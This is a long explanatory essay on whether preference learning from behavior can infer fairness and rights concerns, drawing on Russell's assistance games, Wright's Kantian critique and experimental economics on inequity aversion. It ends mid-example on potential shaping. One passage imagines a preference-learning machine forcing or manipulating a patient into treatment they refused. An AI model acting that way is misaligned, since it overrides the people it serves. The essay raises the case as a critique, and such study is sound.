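# Whether preference learning from behavior can identify fairness and rights concerns

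## What would it mean to learn fairness and rights from behavior?

Preference learning is a family of methods that machines use to infer what people want from what they do, so that they can act on those wants without a programmer having to write them out. Much of the work concerns simple wants, such as a quicker route or a cup of coffee. People also care whether a division is fair, what they owe one another and what nobody may do to them, and critics doubt that a machine could learn these concerns by watching choices. A common answer is that preferences, properly understood, already include them. The strength of that answer depends on how much behavior can reveal. For example, if A has 10 dollars to divide with B and gives B 4, an observer sees the division but not the reason for it.

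### How a machine learns what someone wants

In the usual description of a decision problem, a *state* is the current situation, here A holding 10 dollars with B across the table. An *action* is something A can do in that state, here any offer from 0 to 10 dollars, and the *menu* is the set of options available at the moment of choice. Each action leads to a new state, possibly with some chance involved. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent, human or machine, tries to maximize the total over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. A *history* is the full sequence of states and actions.

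People do not choose perfectly, so most learning methods assume some noise. The commonest assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when $\beta$ is zero, and the person picks the best option nearly every time when $\beta$ is large. Suppose that offering 4 dollars is worth 5.7 to A and offering 5 dollars is worth 5.0. With $\beta = 1$, A offers 4 about twice as often as 5. With $\beta = 5$, the ratio is about 33 to 1. Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding 100 to both would not change A's observable behavior.

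Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists in their field assume people always choose the best option, but have passing tastes that the observer can't see. If those tastes follow a particular probability distribution, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann noise. The same choice by A can therefore be modeled as an error or as a response to a reason the observer missed, and this ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about motives.

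Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works in the opposite direction, using observed behavior to infer the reward function that the agent appears to be pursuing. IRL can work at very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences, learned from 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

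In *reward modeling*, people judge behavior instead of demonstrating it as they would in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a loop in which a program acts under its current policy, people compare pairs of segments of its behavior, a model learns from those comparisons to score behavior, and the program trains on the scores. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats the two methods as closely related because both learn from human input and differ mainly in the form of that input. They also share a limitation here, since neither method's input includes people's reasons. If a rater prefers a 4-dollar offer to a 1-dollar offer, the comparison records that preference but not the reason for it.

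In both methods, the machine only observes people or, at most, asks them questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a setting, now known as an *assistance game*, in which the machine also acts. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot should learn that the human wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Acting alone, this person makes two paperclips. A robot that treats this as a plain demonstration will infer a strong preference and make 90 more paperclips, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does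 better to make one of each, to signal a nearly equal preference. Behavior in an assistance game can therefore include teaching, and A could tell the machine why B got 4 dollars.

### The whole-history reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the inventors of assistance games, has given the best-known account of preferences as the thing machines should learn. He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell calls these preferences "all-encompassing", covering everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes them more technically as "preferences among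 lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a gamble in which each future has some probability. In a passage of the book that the magazine editor Nathan Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell rejects the idea of installing a value system in machines and proposes that they learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer".

According to the whole-history reply, preferences over entire histories can include fairness, rights and duties, so a machine that learns preferences leaves nothing out. If A minds unequal divisions, A ranks histories with equal divisions higher. If A thinks it wrong to keep what B earned, A gives a low rank to histories in which A keeps it, however rich A ends up.

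The appeal to whole histories matters to this argument because a record of who finally holds what does not show whether B did A a favor last week or whether A promised B a share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics of preference-based alignment, make the same point about reward functions. A reward function that scores one moment at a time cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless someone has built the relevant past into the description of each state, whereas a utility function over whole sequences can. Russell also defines behavior broadly, to cover choices, inaction, requests, commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures, so a critic who considers only a single payment has not addressed the strongest form of the reply. He also does not give every preference full weight. He told Gardels that a person's right to life trumps someone else's deeply held religious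 belief that requires killing that person.

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) objects in *Humanity Compatible* that the reply misdescribes the people being observed. People look for efficient ways to get what they happen to want, but they can also act for moral reasons, as when they help others or refrain from murder or from breaking an important promise. Kant called this capacity to act out of respect for moral law our "humanity", and Wright considers it the foundation of our rights. In *Humanity Compatible AI*, Wright says the disagreement is about how a machine should interpret behavior. Russell would have it read our actions as efforts to maximize a ranking of possible future lives, and Wright as efforts to act autonomously.

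Wright imagines a patient who declines a needed treatment out of fear of pain, despite knowing that it would serve their overall good. Wright argues that the preference account has to call the refusal a mistake that better information would correct, even though the patient already knows what reason recommends and gives in to fear. A machine working from that account might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate them into it. The machine Wright proposes instead would first respect the refusal, then help the patient with the fear.

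The reply can accommodate part of this. A person who acts for a moral reason can still have a ranking, and economists already include moral reasons in utility functions. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), for instance, models people whose utility combines concern for others' payoffs with universalization reasoning, in which they consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the model, people who give that reasoning more weight offer more and refuse more low offers. Russell also denies that choices simply display preferences. A machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose, so he concludes that machines must take actual human cognition into account.

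That allowance for error makes Wright's worry about the patient harder to dismiss, however, because a machine that can treat a move as a blunder may treat a refusal as one too. One could add to the reply that the patient also prefers not to be overruled, but then the refusal counts because of how strongly the patient holds that preference, whereas for Wright it counts because the decision is the patient's to make. Both readings could fit the same observed refusals but imply different treatment of the next patient. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue separately that machines should respond to what there is good reason to do, even when people want something else. That dispute concerns what machines should aim at and would remain even if behavior revealed everyone's preferences perfectly.

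### Five reasons to give away 4 dollars

Divisions like the one between A and B are well studied. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In the *dictator game*, the second person has no say. A's offer is ordinary. *Fairness, not Emotion, Drives Socioeconomic Decision Making* (2024) reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 45 percent and that responders refuse offers below about 20 percent roughly half the time.

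Given those refusals, A may only be prudent. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and that the offer with the best expected payoff is usually well above zero, in some studies as high as half. It also reports that responses to very unfair offers differ greatly between societies, with almost all Gusii refusing them and almost all Shuar accepting them. An accurate fear of refusal could therefore explain A's 4 dollar offer among the Gusii, but would be a poor explanation for the same offer among the Shuar. An observer needs to know what A believes about B to infer much about A from the offer.

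A may instead dislike unequal outcomes, which economists call *inequity aversion*. Or A may be returning a favor because B helped A last week. This is *reciprocity*, a willingness to give something up to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment, even with nothing to gain later. Or B may have done two fifths of the work that earned the money, and A may think B has a right to 4 dollars of it. Or A may want to look good. *Ultimatum game* (2023) describes a hypothesis that proposers want to show the experimenter they are not greedy. A wish to seem fair could also explain gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Asking A would help, but if A wants to look good, A has a reason to say that B deserved the money.

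### Predicting A and knowing A's reasons

A learner might try to predict what A will do in settings like those it has already seen, predict what A will do in new settings, or identify A's motive. These aims are easy to confuse, but success at the first doesn't guarantee success at either of the others.

Two versions of A could have the same beliefs about B but different values. The selfish A cares only about dollars kept. The inequity-averse A values dollars kept minus one eighth of the square of the gap between the two shares. (The standard economic model, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, uses a different penalty.) The acceptance chances below are invented, though not far from what experiments find. The other columns give the expected value of each offer to each version of A.

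| Offer to B | Chance B accepts | Selfish A, B can refuse | Inequity-averse A, B can refuse | Selfish A, B cannot refuse | Inequity-averse A, B cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

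When B can refuse, the selfish A and the inequity-averse A both offer 4. When B cannot refuse, the selfish A keeps everything, while the inequity-averse A still gives 4. A learner that had seen only their best choices in the ultimatum game could not tell them apart. In statistical terms, A's motive is not *identifiable* from those data, meaning that another motive allowed by the assumptions would produce the same observations however many the learner collected. Their mistakes might help distinguish them. With Boltzmann noise, the selfish A would offer 3 nearly as often as 5, while the inequity-averse A would offer 5 much more often than 3. But a learner can rely on this difference only if its model of human error is numerically precise.

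For familiar settings none of this matters, and a learner can do without rewards altogether. *Imitation learning* fits a policy directly to records of states and actions, with no assumption that anyone is maximizing anything. Putting a reward function on top of the policy does not by itself add understanding, as a simple construction in Rawat and Rust's survey makes plain. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it:

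$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, this reward reproduces the person's behavior exactly, whatever their motives were. Exponentiating the logarithm gives back the original probability, and because the probabilities in every state sum to one, the value of every future state is zero and does not affect any choice.

For the selfish A, the fitted reward is a reward for the act of offering 4 dollars, just large enough to explain how often A does it. It makes A appear to dislike offering 1 dollar, when A avoids that offer because B would probably refuse it. If B loses the power to refuse, this reward function still predicts an offer of 4, because it doesn't account for refusals, but A keeps all 10. Rawat and Rust explain that the fitted reward has absorbed the value of what used to follow from each action, so it goes wrong when something else follows.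 In a robotics example they cite, an imitation method trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, and the ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A method designed to separate the reward from the workings of the training environment let the ant develop a new, crawling gait.

Economists care about the difference because governments often want to know the effect of a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little over the years to support a purely statistical forecast. Rawat and Rust describe work in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated their behavior under others. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gasoline could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon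 emissions. The reliability of such a forecast depends on the assumptions used to identify drivers' preferences.

Predicting behavior in a new setting does not always require knowing the whole motive. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that data can settle some predictions about changed circumstances even when the reward function is not fully identified. If a learner only had to predict what A would do once B could no longer refuse, it would need to distinguish fear of refusal from the other four motives, but not those four from each other. Each further change requires another distinction. If nobody will ever find out what A gave, the learner must determine whether A wanted to look good. If B did most of the work, it must determine whether A was evening out the shares or giving B what B had earned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more generally that without information about why someone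 prefers an option, a model is unlikely to extend the preference to novel options in ways that person would endorse.

A machine that acts for A will meet many such changes and cause some of them itself. It may be able to bargain faster than B, work where B cannot see it, or learn exactly how little B would accept. If A gave 4 dollars out of fear that B would refuse less, the machine helps A by finding the smallest offer B will accept. But if A gave the 4 dollars because B had a right to them, a machine that talks B down to 2 has taken B's money on A's behalf.

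## What do choices in money games reveal about inequity aversion?

Inequity aversion is the easiest of A's possible motives to study because economists can set every payoff in a laboratory. The players are usually anonymous strangers who interact only once, so A has no past favor to return and no reputation with B to protect. They also start as equals and get their roles by chance, which makes an equal split the natural standard of fairness. In ordinary life, an observer would first have to work out what division A considers fair, since A might think, for example, that whoever earned the money should keep more of it.

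### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Most of this research uses a utility function from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two players it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

where $x_i$ is the player's own payoff and $x_j$ is the other player's. The player loses $\alpha$ for every dollar of being behind and $\beta$ for every dollar of being ahead. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann formula.) Suppose A keeps 7 dollars and B gets 3. If A's $\beta$ is 0.25, the division is worth 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6 to A. If B's $\alpha$ is 0.5, it is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to B. For a selfish player both numbers are zero and only the money counts.

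Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so $\alpha$ is never smaller than $\beta$, and that $\beta$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A player who is ahead and has a $\beta$ of 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player, because the transfer costs one dollar and closes the gap by two. At a $\beta$ of 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 4 will give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from a person who has more.

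*Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2023), compares the main models of how people care about a division of money. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. This is much like the Fehr–Schmidt model when there are two players, but the models differ when there are three. If player A has 10 of 30 dollars, a fair share, A is equally content whether the other two have 10 each or one has 20 and the other nothing. In the second case, a Fehr–Schmidt player would mind having less than one player and more than the other.

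Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least. In the basic version of their model, nobody wants to make another person poorer, so it cannot explain why anyone refuses money in the ultimatum game. Their experiments found much of the generosity it describes. With their own payoff fixed at 400 units, 69 percent of participants let the other person have 750 instead of 400. Half were willing to take 375 instead of 400 themselves so that the other person would get 750. Anyone with an $\alpha$ above zero should have chosen 400 each in both choices.

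### Refusals reveal more than offers

In an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, suppose A offers B an amount $s$ below 5. If B accepts, B ends up behind by $10 - 2s$, so the deal is worth $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$ to B. Refusing is worth zero. B therefore refuses any offer below

$$s' = \frac{10\,\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

An $\alpha$ of one third gives a threshold of 2 dollars. At 0.467, a recent estimate of the average, the threshold is about 2.4, and at 0.75 it is 3. The threshold stays below 5 however large $\alpha$ becomes.

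An observer can also calculate $\alpha$ from the offers B accepts and refuses. If B will take anything above 3 dollars and nothing below it, B's $\alpha$ is 3 / (10 − 6) = 0.75. This method works well in the middle of the range but badly at the ends. A threshold of 4 means an $\alpha$ of 2, while a threshold of 4.5 means an $\alpha$ of 4.5, so a small error in measuring a very demanding responder's threshold causes a large error in $\alpha$. A responder who accepts even an offer of zero might be selfish or might be glad to see A do well, and the observer can't tell which because there are no refusals to compare.

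Offers are much less informative. If B accepts, an offer of $s$ is worth

$$10 - s - \beta(10 - 2s) = 10(1-\beta) - (1-2\beta)\,s$$

to A. For any $\beta$ below 0.5 this falls as $s$ rises, so A wants to give as little as B will take. If A knows that B's threshold is 2.4, A offers 2.4 whether A's $\beta$ is 0, 0.2 or 0.49. Above 0.5, A offers half. At exactly 0.5, A is indifferent among all the offers from 2.4 to 5. An observer who sees 2.4 dollars change hands has learned something about B's threshold, but can't tell whether A is selfish or mildly averse to being ahead.

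Real proposers seldom know the threshold, which makes their offers somewhat more revealing. To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an $\alpha$ of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. The corresponding thresholds are 0, 2.5, 3.3 and 4.4 dollars. A proposer who believes in this distribution and has a $\beta$ below about 0.235 does best to offer 3.3, with a one-in-ten risk of refusal. Between 0.235 and 0.5 the best offer is 4.4, which everyone accepts, and above 0.5 it is 5. An observer could therefore sort proposers into three coarse groups by $\beta$.

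The sorting depends heavily on what proposers believe about responders. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, A's expected value is 5.25 from offering 3.3 and 5.28 from offering 4.4. If A thought that 9 percent of responders were demanding instead of 10 percent, A would switch to 3.3 and look selfish. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, found an extreme case. So many of their responders demanded a large share that a proposer with accurate beliefs should have offered half, whatever their $\beta$. Fewer than half of the participants did. The rest may have misjudged the responders or liked the gamble, so their offers are weak evidence of how they felt about being ahead.

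When people compete, their choices can reveal nothing about inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt analyze a game in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only the highest. They prove that at least two proposers will offer everything, for any combination of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by outbidding the rest than by losing to them. When other researchers ran the game in four countries, with nine proposers per responder, the responder was getting practically all the money within five or six rounds. A learner that had observed people only in such markets would have no evidence that any of them minded inequality. Fehr and Schmidt point out that selfish and inequity-averse proposers could behave differently if the winner were allowed to withdraw the offer at the last moment, leaving everyone with nothing.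 A selfish winner would let an unequal deal stand, while a strongly inequity-averse one might withdraw.

### What dictator games add

In a dictator game, A's beliefs about B no longer matter. Under the linear model, each dollar A gives, up to an equal split, changes A's utility by $2\beta - 1$. A therefore keeps all 10 dollars if $\beta$ is below 0.5 and gives until the shares are equal if $\beta$ is above 0.5. A's choice can distinguish strong aversion to being ahead from anything weaker, but it can't distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.49 from complete selfishness.

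The model also implies that nobody would give 2 dollars out of 10. If the first 2 dollars were worth giving, the next 3 would be too. The only exception is a person whose $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, who is indifferent among all gifts from 0 to 5 dollars. Yet gifts between nothing and half are common. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this and suggested that some people's dislike of being ahead is not linear.

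One way to repair the model is to square the gap, as in the earlier example of an inequity-averse A. If A's utility falls by one twenty-fourth of the squared gap, A gives 2 dollars, because narrowing the remaining gap of 6 is not worth a third dollar. Another repair is to keep the penalty linear and allow for error. For an A whose $\beta$ is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6.0 and giving 2 dollars is worth 5.6, so with Boltzmann noise of ordinary size A would give 2 dollars about two thirds as often as nothing. An observer who sees one gift of 2 dollars cannot tell whether A preferred that division, as the first repair implies, or would have preferred to keep all the money, as the second implies.

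Blanco and colleagues solved part of this problem by giving each dictator a list of 21 choices. One option was always 20 pounds for the dictator and nothing for the other person, and the alternative was an equal payment to both that rose in steps from nothing to 20 pounds each. In the example with A's 10 dollars, if A is indifferent between keeping all 10 and both players getting 6, then $10 - 10\beta = 6$ and A's $\beta$ is 0.4. The point at which a person switches to the equal payment identifies any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 to within the size of a step. Two of the 61 people Blanco and colleagues analyzed chose nothing for both over 20 pounds for themselves alone. About a tenth chose 20 pounds for themselves and nothing for the other person over 20 pounds each, which suggests that they enjoyed being ahead, a possibility that Fehr and Schmidt had left out of their model.

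Even perfect data from two-player games can't always distinguish a dislike of being ahead from a concern for the players' total earnings, as Blanco and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose one person dislikes being behind, with an $\alpha$ of 1, doesn't mind being ahead, and gets 0.25 of extra utility for every dollar the two players earn between them. Suppose another doesn't care about the total but has an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of one sixth. The first person's utility is always one and a half times the second's, so given the same beliefs, they will make the same choices in every two-player game, even though only the second dislikes being ahead.

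Games with a third player can separate concern for equality from concern for the total payoff, but the results depend on who plays. In a study that Fehr and Charness describe, Engelmann and Strobel had about 380 economics and business students choose among divisions for three people, with the chooser's own payoff fixed. The students cared about the total and about the person with the least, while equality itself had no significant influence. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt then gave similar choices to students of other subjects and to bank employees, most of whom put equality ahead of the total.

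### How stable are the estimates?

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. After weighting for the precision of each estimate and the number of estimates from each study, the average $\alpha$ is 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average $\beta$ is 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). Both averages are clearly above zero, which is good evidence that people in these experiments were not simply maximizing their own money.

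The estimates vary widely around their averages. Of the 145 estimates of $\alpha$, 57 were zero or negative, as were 21 of the 144 estimates of $\beta$. Among the studies that estimated both, $\alpha$ was larger than $\beta$ only about 40 percent of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Almost none of the variation in $\alpha$ came from sampling error. About 58 percent came from differences between studies and 42 percent from differences among estimates within the same study.

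The type of task explains some of this. Nunnari and Pozzi separated games in which the other player's actions affect the result, such as the ultimatum game, from simple choices, in which one person picks a division. In their regression, the average $\alpha$ is 0.24 in simple choices and 0.83 in games. In an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, a player with an $\alpha$ of 0.24 would refuse offers below 1.6 dollars, and a player with an $\alpha$ of 0.83 would refuse offers below 3.1 dollars. The average $\beta$ is lower in games, at 0.23 compared with 0.37 in simple choices. If $\alpha$ measured only a dislike of having less, it should not matter how the shortfall came about. Nunnari and Pozzi think that in games $\alpha$ also reflects reciprocity, since B may be punishing A for a stingy offer.

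They also looked for signs that researchers or journals had suppressed inconvenient results. Some patterns were suspicious, including an absence of imprecise estimates with a strongly negative $\alpha$, but there were also innocent explanations, and they found no compelling evidence of bias. When they corrected for it anyway, they got an $\alpha$ of about 0.34 and a $\beta$ of about 0.40. Both are still positive, but $\beta$ is now the larger of the two.

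The average does not describe a typical person. In the linear model without errors, someone with the average $\beta$ of 0.331 keeps everything in a dictator game, yet according to Fehr and Charness dictators give away about 20 percent on average. A population containing some people with a high $\beta$ and many with a low one can produce that figure. A machine that serves A needs A's own parameters, and the evidence for those is weaker than the evidence for the average.

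### The same person in another game

Blanco and colleagues tested directly whether the same parameters describe a person's choices across different games. The participants, all students of subjects other than economics, played four games once each, with no feedback until the end. The experimenters estimated each person's $\alpha$ from refusals in the ultimatum game and $\beta$ from the list of 21 dictator choices, then used these numbers to predict what the same person would do in the other games.

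In one of the other two games, a *public-good game*, two players each have 10 pounds, and every pound that either contributes pays 70 pence to both. Contributing therefore raises the pair's total but leaves the contributor with less. In the other, a *sequential prisoner's dilemma*, one player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and the second sees that choice before making their own. Each gets 14 pounds if both cooperate and 10 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 17 and leaves the other with 7. If the first player cooperates, the second can gain 3 pounds by defecting but ends up 10 pounds ahead, so the model predicts that people will return cooperation if their $\beta$ is above 0.3.

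| Choice | Who should be more likely to make it | People in that group who made it | Other people who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | $\beta$ above 0.5 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute to the public good | $\beta$ above 0.3 | 31 of 41 | 13 of 20 |
| Cooperate first | $\alpha$ below 0.52 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return cooperation | $\beta$ above 0.3 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

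Only returned cooperation shows a sizable difference in the predicted direction, and even there more than half of the people predicted to cooperate did not. The 13 contributors in the second row are especially hard to reconcile with the model, because it predicts that people with a $\beta$ below 0.3 will contribute nothing, whatever they expect of the other player.

The model predicted the totals much better than it predicted individual choices. It predicted at least 33 offers of half, and there were 29. It predicted that 20 people would give nothing to the public good, assuming everyone else expected their partner to contribute, and 17 gave nothing. An economist who had used different people in each game would have taken these totals as support for the model, even though it was largely wrong about which people would make these choices.

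A third of the participants were consistent in a way the model does not capture, so the choices were not random. Nine cooperated or shared in four different decisions, and eleven declined to in all four. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives matter in different games and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can approximate the effect of each motive in its own game, so it fits the group's overall choices, but a parameter estimated in one game doesn't predict a person's behavior in a game that involves another motive. They warn that predictions for new games are problematic, since nobody can know in advance which motive a new game will bring out.

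With 61 people who made each choice once, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Single decisions are also noisy measurements, which weakens correlations even when the motive is stable. But a learner that has watched A play one game and has to act for A in another is in the same position. The one success in the table involved a choice much like the one used to measure $\beta$, between being far ahead and being equal, and the player did not have to guess anything about the other player.

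### How common is selfishness?

It is easier to sort people into broad types than to estimate their exact parameters. The published version of *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) concludes that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, rather than being purely self-interested. The working paper gives figures from a test in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division and an unequal one, at varying cost to themselves. Experimenters classify people as selfish, altruistic, spiteful or inequity-averse by how much they will pay to raise or lower the other person's payoff, both when ahead and when behind.

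In samples of the general population, between 5 and 20 percent of people were classified as selfish, compared with between 29 and 58 percent of students. The early experiments, which relied on students, therefore probably overestimated selfishness. Inequity-averse people made up between 23 and 68 percent of the general population and no more than 12 percent of students. A learner trained mostly on one group could be badly wrong about the other group's preferences.

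These shares partly reflect the prices in the test, which includes choices where helping or harming someone costs very little. A person who gives up a few cents to help counts as having a social preference even if they would not give up 5 dollars. Fehr and Charness defend the low prices by arguing that everyday life is full of chances to help or punish others with little sacrifice.

The overall share of each type appears fairly stable over time. When a German panel took the test in 2016 and again in 2018, the inequity-averse share went from 65 to 68 percent and the selfish share from 5 to 8 percent. Individuals may still have changed type, since the experiment by Blanco and colleagues found that totals can match when individual results do not. The shares vary a good deal between countries. Researchers in Denmark used the same test and classified 23 percent as inequity-averse and 20 percent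 as selfish.

### Moral wiggle room

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that people act fairly because they care about the outcome. People might instead act fairly because they don't want to seem unfair, to others or to themselves. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, designed an experiment to separate these motives.

In the basic version, A chose between an unequal split, with 6 dollars for A and 1 for B, and an equal split of 5 dollars each. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, A chooses the equal split if $6 - 5\beta < 5$, which means $\beta > 0.2$. The equal split was chosen by 74 percent of the people in A's position.

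In the other version, A could still take 6 or 5 but did not know what B would get. The payoffs were equally likely to be as before or to have B's amounts swapped, so that taking 6 would give B 5 and taking 5 would give B only 1. A could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Among people whose payoffs were as before, half clicked, and three quarters of those chose the equal division. Everyone who did not click took the 6. The share who chose the equal division fell to 37.5 percent, although the money at stake was the same.

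Inequity aversion cannot explain this. For an A with a $\beta$ of 0.4, taking 6 without looking is worth 4.0 if the payoffs are as before and 5.6 if they are swapped, or 4.8 on average. By looking first, A can take the equal 5 in one case and the 6 in the other, for an average of 5.3. Looking is the better choice for anyone with a $\beta$ above 0.2, the same people who choose the equal division in the basic version. If dislike of inequality had produced the 74 percent, about as many should have clicked to look. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

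The two motives call for different help from a machine. Suppose the machine has watched A choose 5 dollars each and now handles A's money. If A dislikes unequal outcomes, the machine should find out what B will get before it acts. If A only wants to avoid feeling selfish, A might be happier if the machine took the 6 dollars and never mentioned B. The original choice fits both motives, so the machine would learn more by watching whether A asks about B.

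One explanation is that people judge their own character by their behavior, much as an outsider would. Grossman and van der Weele built a model of this idea, which Fehr and Charness summarize. In the model, strong altruists click to see the consequences and then share, while selfish people never share. Weak altruists share if taking the 6 dollars would plainly mark them as selfish. They stay ignorant if they can, because taking the money without knowing the consequences is weaker evidence of selfishness. In the basic version of the game, an observer would see weak and strong altruists make the same choice.

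Later experiments have considerably weakened the self-image explanation for why people choose not to learn the payoffs. In six studies with about 6,400 people, Exley and Kessler had some participants divide money between two others, with nothing for themselves. These participants could not appear selfish to anyone, so if self-image were the only reason for ignorance, they should always have chosen to learn the payoffs. Ignorance fell by only 14 to 34 percent, depending on the study. Most ignorance seems to come from inattention, confusion, laziness, reluctance to trade one person's payoff against another's, and a wish to avoid bad news. Grossman also found that the default had a large effect. About 45 percent of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 percent when they had to click either way, and 3 percent when they had to click to avoid learning.

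The original effect was also unusually large. A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covering about 6,500 people, found that 57 percent chose fairly with full information and 41 percent when they could stay ignorant. When Carpenter and Robbett gave participants 45 dictator choices at many different prices, the chance to stay ignorant did not significantly change the estimated parameters. The price lists that economists use to measure $\beta$ may therefore be less affected by this problem than a single conspicuous choice. But A's failure to click is also weak evidence about A's motives, because A may not have noticed the button.

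Concern for what other people think has stronger support. Andreoni and Bernheim had dictators divide 20 dollars, knowing that everyone present would learn the outcomes. When the dictator's choice always took effect, 57 percent split the money equally. When there was an even chance that the computer would override the choice and give the recipient nothing, only 28 percent split it equally. The other 72 percent gave nothing, so nobody could tell whether they or the computer had made the decision. Most money games are anonymous, which should keep this motive weak, but most of the behavior that a machine could learn from is not anonymous.

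Neither kind of image concern easily explains why B would refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. B gives up real money to leave A with nothing, which doesn't obviously make B look generous. Evidence that people dislike being behind is therefore less open to this objection than evidence that they dislike being ahead, though B could still be responding to A's intentions.

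## Why does the same behavior fit many different motives?

In all of these money games, the experimenters knew what every outcome paid. Outside the laboratory, a learner might see A spend a Saturday helping B move house without knowing what A gave up to help, how much the help mattered to B, or whether A enjoys carrying furniture. It would have to infer all of this from the same choices it uses to infer A's concern for B. Many combinations of these factors and A's concern for B fit those choices equally well, however long the learner watches.

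### Potential shaping

Stuart Russell, with Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada, described one source of this ambiguity in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. Then change the reward for every action by adding the discounted potential of the state it leads to and subtracting the potential of the state it starts from:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

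Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. This change, called *potential shaping*, doesn't change the best policy. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so over a long history everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. A can't choose the starting state, so shaping doesn't favor any action over another.

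Suppose A receives some money every week and can either keep it or share it with B. If A keeps it, A is ahead of B the following week, and if A shares it, the two are even. The discount factor is 0.9. In the plain version of A's reward function, the reward is 1 for keeping the money and 0 for sharing it. The shaped version uses a potential of 10 for being even and 0 for being ahead.

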